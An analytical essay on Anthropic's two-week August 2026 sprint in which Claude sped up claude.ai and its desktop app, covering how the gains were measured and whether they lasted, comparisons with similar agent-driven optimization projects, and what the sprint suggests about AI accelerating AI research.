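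Such a test can detect very small effects on a site of this size. If load times vary so widely that their standard deviation equals their average, a team needs about 160,000 loads in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% improvement. Claude.ai gets that many visits about every eight minutes. The team would still run the test for at least a day, to include people in every time zone.

Anthropic released changes to employees first, which can't provide a fair comparison because employees aren't typical customers. A random split would also have shown which of the many edits in a release helped.

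Flags work less well for measuring the whole sprint. Most of the changes probably had no flag, so engineers couldn't switch back to the old app. Adding up the separate results wouldn't work either, because two changes may remove the same delay. The best method would have been to keep a random 1% of users on the August 13 version of the website until the sprint ended. But those users would have missed two weeks of fixes, and engineers would have had to keep the old version working as the servers changed. Few companies would do this to make a good result more certain, and with a fivefold improvement in launch time, they would learn little from it.

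### Whether the gains lasted

As of early December 2026, there seem to be no public speed figures for the apps from after August 27, and users' opinions are scarce. Qureshi wrote in a September 24 article that readers might have noticed everything feeling "a lot snappier lately", but that was the day after Anthropic announced the improvement, when people were primed to notice it.

Traffic doesn't settle the question. *Claude 10月网站访问量12.53亿次创历史新高，超过OpenAI ChatGPT和谷歌Gemini* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report based on Similarweb data, gives a record 1.253 billion visits to claude.ai in October, up 23.8% from September. A faster site may have encouraged people to come back, but Anthropic had also released Opus 5.5 on September 22, and a better model is a more likely reason to visit than a page that loads two seconds sooner.

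October had about a third more visits than August, and the extra load on the servers that fetch old conversations made the gains harder to keep. If claude.ai was still as fast in October as at the end of August, faster launches alone saved about 28,500 hours a day, by the same calculation as before.

Gradual slowdowns would take a long time to undo the largest improvements. If every wait grew by 5% a month, it would be almost three years before a fresh load took 3.1 seconds again. Starting a chat on the web, which improved the least, would be as slow as before in under nine months. A sudden fault could undo improvements much faster. For example, an update could stop the desktop app's code cache from working, and the CI check on instruction counts wouldn't catch that.

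Claude.ai's history is a reason for some caution. The switch to ready-made files, announced by Anthropic in March 2026, also made the prompt appear 50% faster and moving between pages noticeably quicker, according to besthub.dev. Less than five months later, a quarter of fresh loads still took more than three seconds, and users were complaining. Either the site had been even slower before March, or new code had reversed part of the gain.

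Outsiders could check at least the website's speed. Google publishes 75th-percentile loading times for many popular sites, collected from Chrome users who agree to share them. These times measure when the main content appears, which can be earlier or later than when the user can type. Still, if they dropped steeply in August and then stayed flat, that would be good evidence that the improvement was real and had lasted.

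## What the sprint shows about the pace of AI progress

The timings show how much faster the apps became, but not how much Claude sped up the work. The engineers' surprise is one clue. Pogorelec quotes Issac G. as saying, "You could not have convinced me this was possible even six months ago." Issac G. works for the company that sells Claude, and METR's study of experienced programmers showed that such impressions can be wrong. Still, few people were in a better position to know what Claude could do in early 2026.

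### What had changed in six months

AI agents could already make large individual optimizations by then. In *What happened in december 2025 or how I got a 40x speedup?*, the programmer mliezun (2026) describes giving a series of models the same prompt over 15 months, asking them to speed up the interpreter (the program that runs the code) for Grotsky, a toy programming language. The models achieved little until November or December 2025, when a new generation made the 40-fold speedup possible. The interpreter was very slow to begin with, which helps explain the size of the gain, but earlier models had failed with the same prompt.

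Luu also says that optimization began to take less effort in about November 2025. Soon afterward, Luu used an agent to build a program that plays the board game Azul. The program became the strongest in the world by a wide margin, and Luu estimates that it took about a hundredth of the time spent on the second-strongest.

The new development in August was probably the number of optimizations Claude could work on at once with little supervision. Someone running a single agent can read all its work and reject the bad edits. In a sprint with more than 200 merges a day, even a modest share of bad edits would overwhelm the people approving the merges.

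METR's measurements suggest how quickly agents were becoming more reliable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate each model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. It doubles about every 3.6 months, so it roughly triples in six.

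Few of the sprint's changes can have needed such a long horizon. Claude sped up the message tree routine in an hour, for example. But a longer horizon also means fewer failures on short tasks. For simplicity, the table assumes that an agent is equally likely to go wrong in each hour's worth of work.

| Time horizon | Failures on one-hour tasks | Failures among 200 such tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 100 |
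| 3 hours | 21% | 41 |
| 9 hours | 7% | 15 |
| 27 hours | 2.5% | 5 |

Engineers would have had to catch about forty failures a day with a three-hour horizon, but five with a 27-hour horizon, and the automatic tests might have found most of those five. So a team might have found the sprint unworkable in February and manageable in August, even though the model could already have written many of the individual fixes in February.

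### How much credit belongs to the engineers

claudenews is skeptical of the idea that Claude did the work. People set the targets and made the tradeoffs, and Anthropic may simply have had "enough engineers and enough instrumentation to attack this aggressively". The blogger thinks the monitoring, automatic checks and feature flags mattered more than the model, and expects that a team without them would soon end up in chaos.

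However, Anthropic had engineers, Datadog and automatic checks before August, and claude.ai was still slow, so those resources were not enough on their own. But perhaps nobody had ever spent two full weeks on speed. The first planned fixes were standard techniques, and a good team without Claude could have finished many of them in that time, though nobody tested this.

The data scientist Max Woolf provides better evidence on what an agent can do without a large team. He described a very similar method two days before Anthropic published its account. *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries* (Woolf, 2026) reports speedups of 2 to 20 times over existing software, depending on the type of program. Woolf began with UMAP, which reduces data with hundreds of measurements per item to a few dimensions so that people can plot it.

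Woolf first told Claude Opus 4.5 to continue until the code was as fast as it could be. The model adjusted a few settings, gained little speed and stopped. Woolf then rewrote the instructions to require the agent to record a baseline before it changed anything, make every benchmark at least 1.2 times as fast, and repeat the process until it ran out of ideas. Woolf also forbade it to tamper with the benchmarks or to use "unsafe" code, which bypasses some of the Rust programming language's protections against memory errors. The new instructions worked, and the agent kept improving the code after it reached the target.

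Anthropic's engineers also started from baselines and numerical targets, then raised the targets when Claude met them. The main difference is how gains were measured. Woolf used a tool that times repeated runs and calculates whether a difference could be noise. That is precise enough to detect gains of 20%, but Claude could also detect much smaller ones by counting operations.

Woolf's results suggest that an agent needs a good benchmark, but not a large staff, to make code faster. Woolf was writing new libraries, though, and didn't have to change an app while millions of people were using it. Anthropic's flags, tests and approvals probably mattered more for releasing the changes safely than for finding them.

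The skeptics are right that people chose the problem. An engineer at Anthropic decided to spend two weeks on speed, and Woolf's two prompts show how much a clear goal can matter. But according to Wang and colleagues, Claude chose some of the smaller things, including the four user journeys to measure and many of the later projects.

### Similar projects elsewhere

Salesforce, which sells business software, reports saving even more time with Claude Code. One of its teams had to move 33 API endpoints, the addresses where other programs send their requests, to a new cloud system. Salesforce estimated this would take 231 person-days by the old method, or seven per endpoint. The team finished in 13 days, which the company describes as 18 times faster.

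That figure compares person-days with elapsed days, so it measures the saving in labor only if one person did all the work. If six people had worked all 13 days, they would have used 78 person-days, a threefold saving. The estimate also allows as much time for the last endpoint as for the first, although people get faster with practice too.

The team gave Claude written rules and examples of finished endpoints. Claude then built, tested and corrected the new versions without help, working on several at once in separate environments. When reviewers found a mistake, the team added the correction to the rules so Claude wouldn't repeat it.

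Anthropic divided its work into thousands of changes, whereas the Salesforce team merged only five pull requests. The largest of the five contained 21 endpoints, so a reviewer would have had much more to read at once than in a typical change at Anthropic. It had 100% test coverage, meaning that the tests ran every line but may not have checked every result.

Salesforce also reports that customer-facing incidents per merged pull request fell by 47.1% in a year. But its developers each merged 79% more pull requests, so incidents per developer fell by only about 5%. Customers are affected by the total number of incidents, which probably changed little. The Decoder's *Salesforce claims AI agents cut a 231-day migration to 13 days* notes that no outside auditor has checked the figures.

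The work on Shopify's Liquid is closer to the sprint because its aim was also speed. Hundreds of people had worked on Liquid over 20 years, yet the agent found its 53% gain. One edit stored the text for every whole number from 0 to 999, so the program no longer had to convert numbers to text 267 times whenever it filled a template. Willison thinks the project would have been impossible without Liquid's 974 unit tests, each of which checks a small part of the program.

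Agents have also worked on software that runs AI models. SkyPilot's *research driven agents* describes an experiment with llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers. SkyPilot sells tools for using cloud computers, so it has a commercial interest in such projects. The agent read papers and studied competing programs, then tested more than 30 ideas on four cloud machines in about three hours. Five worked, making text generation 15% faster on x86 processors, which most PCs use, and 5% faster on ARM processors, which are common in phones. Some of the five came from versions of llama.cpp for graphics chips, where programmers had already combined steps that the ordinary version did separately.

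Luu tried something similar on ripgrep, a file-search tool. After Luu typed a few sentences, an agent changed ripgrep to compile each search pattern into machine code in the background while the search was running. A few simple searches ran two to four times as fast, but the gain on a representative set of searches was about 7%.

| Project | Time | Checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai and the Claude desktop app | 14 days | Operation counts, timings from users, approval of every change | 3.1 times as fast on average |
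| Salesforce's migration | 13 days | Finished examples, automatic tests, review | 33 endpoints moved |
| llama.cpp | About 3 hours | Benchmark and automatic tests | 5% to 15% faster |
| ripgrep | A few minutes of Luu's time | Real searches, including some held back for the final test | About 7% faster |

In all of these projects, the agent could quickly find out whether an edit worked and easily discard it if it didn't. The old version of the program also defined what the new one should do. The agents could therefore try many ideas even if most of them failed, as they did for the agent working on llama.cpp.

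The gain seems to depend heavily on how much people had already focused on speed. Llama.cpp's and ripgrep's developers care a great deal about speed, and the agents improved those tools by a few percent. Claude.ai had far more room for improvement. A second sprint on the same apps would probably gain less, even with a better model.

These results provide little evidence about the quality of the code. The programmer George Hotz, quoted in The Decoder, thinks coding agents will be one of the software industry's most expensive mistakes, because weaker developers at large organizations can't spot the faults in what agents write. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who supports these tools and recently joined Anthropic, has described agents' code as bloated, with "a lot of copy paste".

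Copied code is a particular problem in a web app because users may have to download all of it. Anthropic tested its newest model, Fable 5.2, on small coding tasks, and it combined duplicated code in fewer than 10% of runs. When Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it owned the code, this rose to about 75%, according to documentation quoted by Willison (2026). The standing instructions in August made Claude responsible for the apps' speed, which may have had a similar effect. But the sprint's timings would show bloated code only if it slowed something down.

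### Work that is hard to check

Some of METR's newer tasks have no simple test of success. On coding and optimization tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised that the models fell short on open-ended work.

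One likely reason is the way companies train AI models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and gets a reward when it succeeds. This works well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer immediately. It is much harder to reward a good choice of research direction, because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good.

Originality doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. They also formalized the proof, writing it so that a computer can check every step. Willison quotes Alpöge as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof took far more inventiveness than speeding up a website, but it still answered a precisely stated problem,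 and its correctness didn't depend on anyone's judgment.

Models also make poor decisions in ordinary engineering when quick feedback is missing. For the Azul program, Luu let a model choose how to divide the work among processor cores about twice, and its reasoning was wrong. Luu then spent 30 minutes reading about the subject, and the agent rewrote that part of the program again. Seven people at Anthropic built a replacement for Git, the standard system for tracking code changes, in five months. Claude reviewed much of the work, and the engineers had to steer it away from complicated solutions to hypothetical problems.

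### From a faster website to faster research

The argument that the sprint is evidence of faster AI research is that much of AI researchers' work is also measured optimization. They try to make a training program use fewer chips or a model write more words per second, and they can measure both. If Claude can cut the instructions in the message tree routine by almost half in an hour, it can presumably do the same kind of work on the programs that train its successors.

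In a November 2026 video for investors, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown said that when the company began using AMD's chips, Claude Mythos got Claude running on them in three days, with almost no human help. Moving to a new type of chip had previously taken dozens of engineers several months. As in Salesforce's migration, Claude Mythos could compare its work with a working version. The video was part of a sales pitch for Anthropic's shares, but the task it describes is much closer to AI research than the August sprint was.

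Brown also described compute multipliers, Anthropic's term for discoveries that reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. With a fourfold multiplier, 25 units of computing achieve what would otherwise take 100. Multipliers compound, so two independent improvements of 50% give a combined multiplier of 2.25. Brown expects Claude to eventually find such improvements entirely by itself.

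Making claude.ai faster does almost nothing to help Anthropic build a better model. But a more efficient way to train models frees computing power for more experiments, which may lead to further efficiency gains. If AI research is accelerating itself, it is through work like this on training.

The counterargument is that writing and testing code is only part of research, and the other parts can limit the overall speedup. Suppose half the time on a research project goes into programming that Claude does ten times as fast, and the other half goes into choosing questions and waiting for experiments. The project then takes 55% as long, which makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the programming took no time, research would only become twice as fast.

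Computing power is a large part of this problem. In the sprint, Claude could test an edit on an ordinary computer, and running another thread cost little. Testing an idea about how to train a large model may occupy many expensive chips for weeks. If a company has 1,000 chips and each test needs 100 of them for a week, it can run ten tests a week whether Claude suggests ten ideas or 1,000. More ideas help only if Claude is good at choosing the best ten. Making the training program 15% faster would allow about one or two more tests a week.

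Researchers partly avoid this by testing ideas on small models first. Those tests resemble the operation counts in the sprint, since both stand in for a result that matters more but is harder to measure. Anthropic's engineers could compare their counts with timings from users after the next release. But an idea that helps a small model can fail in a very large one, and researchers may have to wait months to find out.

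Anthropic's code output also suggests that programming is not the only limit on AI progress. According to Willison, the number of changes merged into its main repository rose from about 1,000 on a weekday in January 2026 to more than 30,000 on the busiest day in September. By mid-August it was over 10,000 a day, nearly fifty times the sprint's average. The company replaced its code review system during this period, and the new one may encourage smaller changes, so useful work probably grew less than thirtyfold. Even so, no estimate of its research progress shows an increase close to that size.

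### METR's estimate for Anthropic's research

The most direct evidence on research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's researchers had extensive access to the company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that AI capabilities are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Progress that took a year at the earlier pace would now take about six months, with a range of four to a little over nine.

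METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the increase. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for at least half of the extra progress, AI alone would have raised the pace to at least 1.5 times what it was. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This weakens the argument about scarce computing power, though computing power could still become a limit at, say, five times the old pace.

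Anthropic has its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly come from AI doing the research, not from more computing power or other resources. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's findings show Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version.

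Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, extending the trend would lead to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Mowshowitz likewise thinks full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, could be less than a year away. Both forecasts depend on each improvement speeding up the next. We can't tell from the sprint whether that will happen, because it improved the apps and not the model.

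Progress is also hard to measure. Mowshowitz cites the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's progress on it has been about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Most benchmark tasks have checkable answers, and models are strongest at these. If their judgment is improving more slowly, such an index will overstate how quickly AI is becoming able to take over the rest of the research.

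The sprint adds only a little to METR's estimate. It makes it easier to believe that Claude can do a large amount of measured engineering with few people, which is one way a research lab could speed up, but it doesn't show how much of a lab's work is of that kind. The sprint's evidence is easier to examine than METR's, because anyone with a laptop can time how long claude.ai takes to load. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about Anthropic's research, and much of it had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it.
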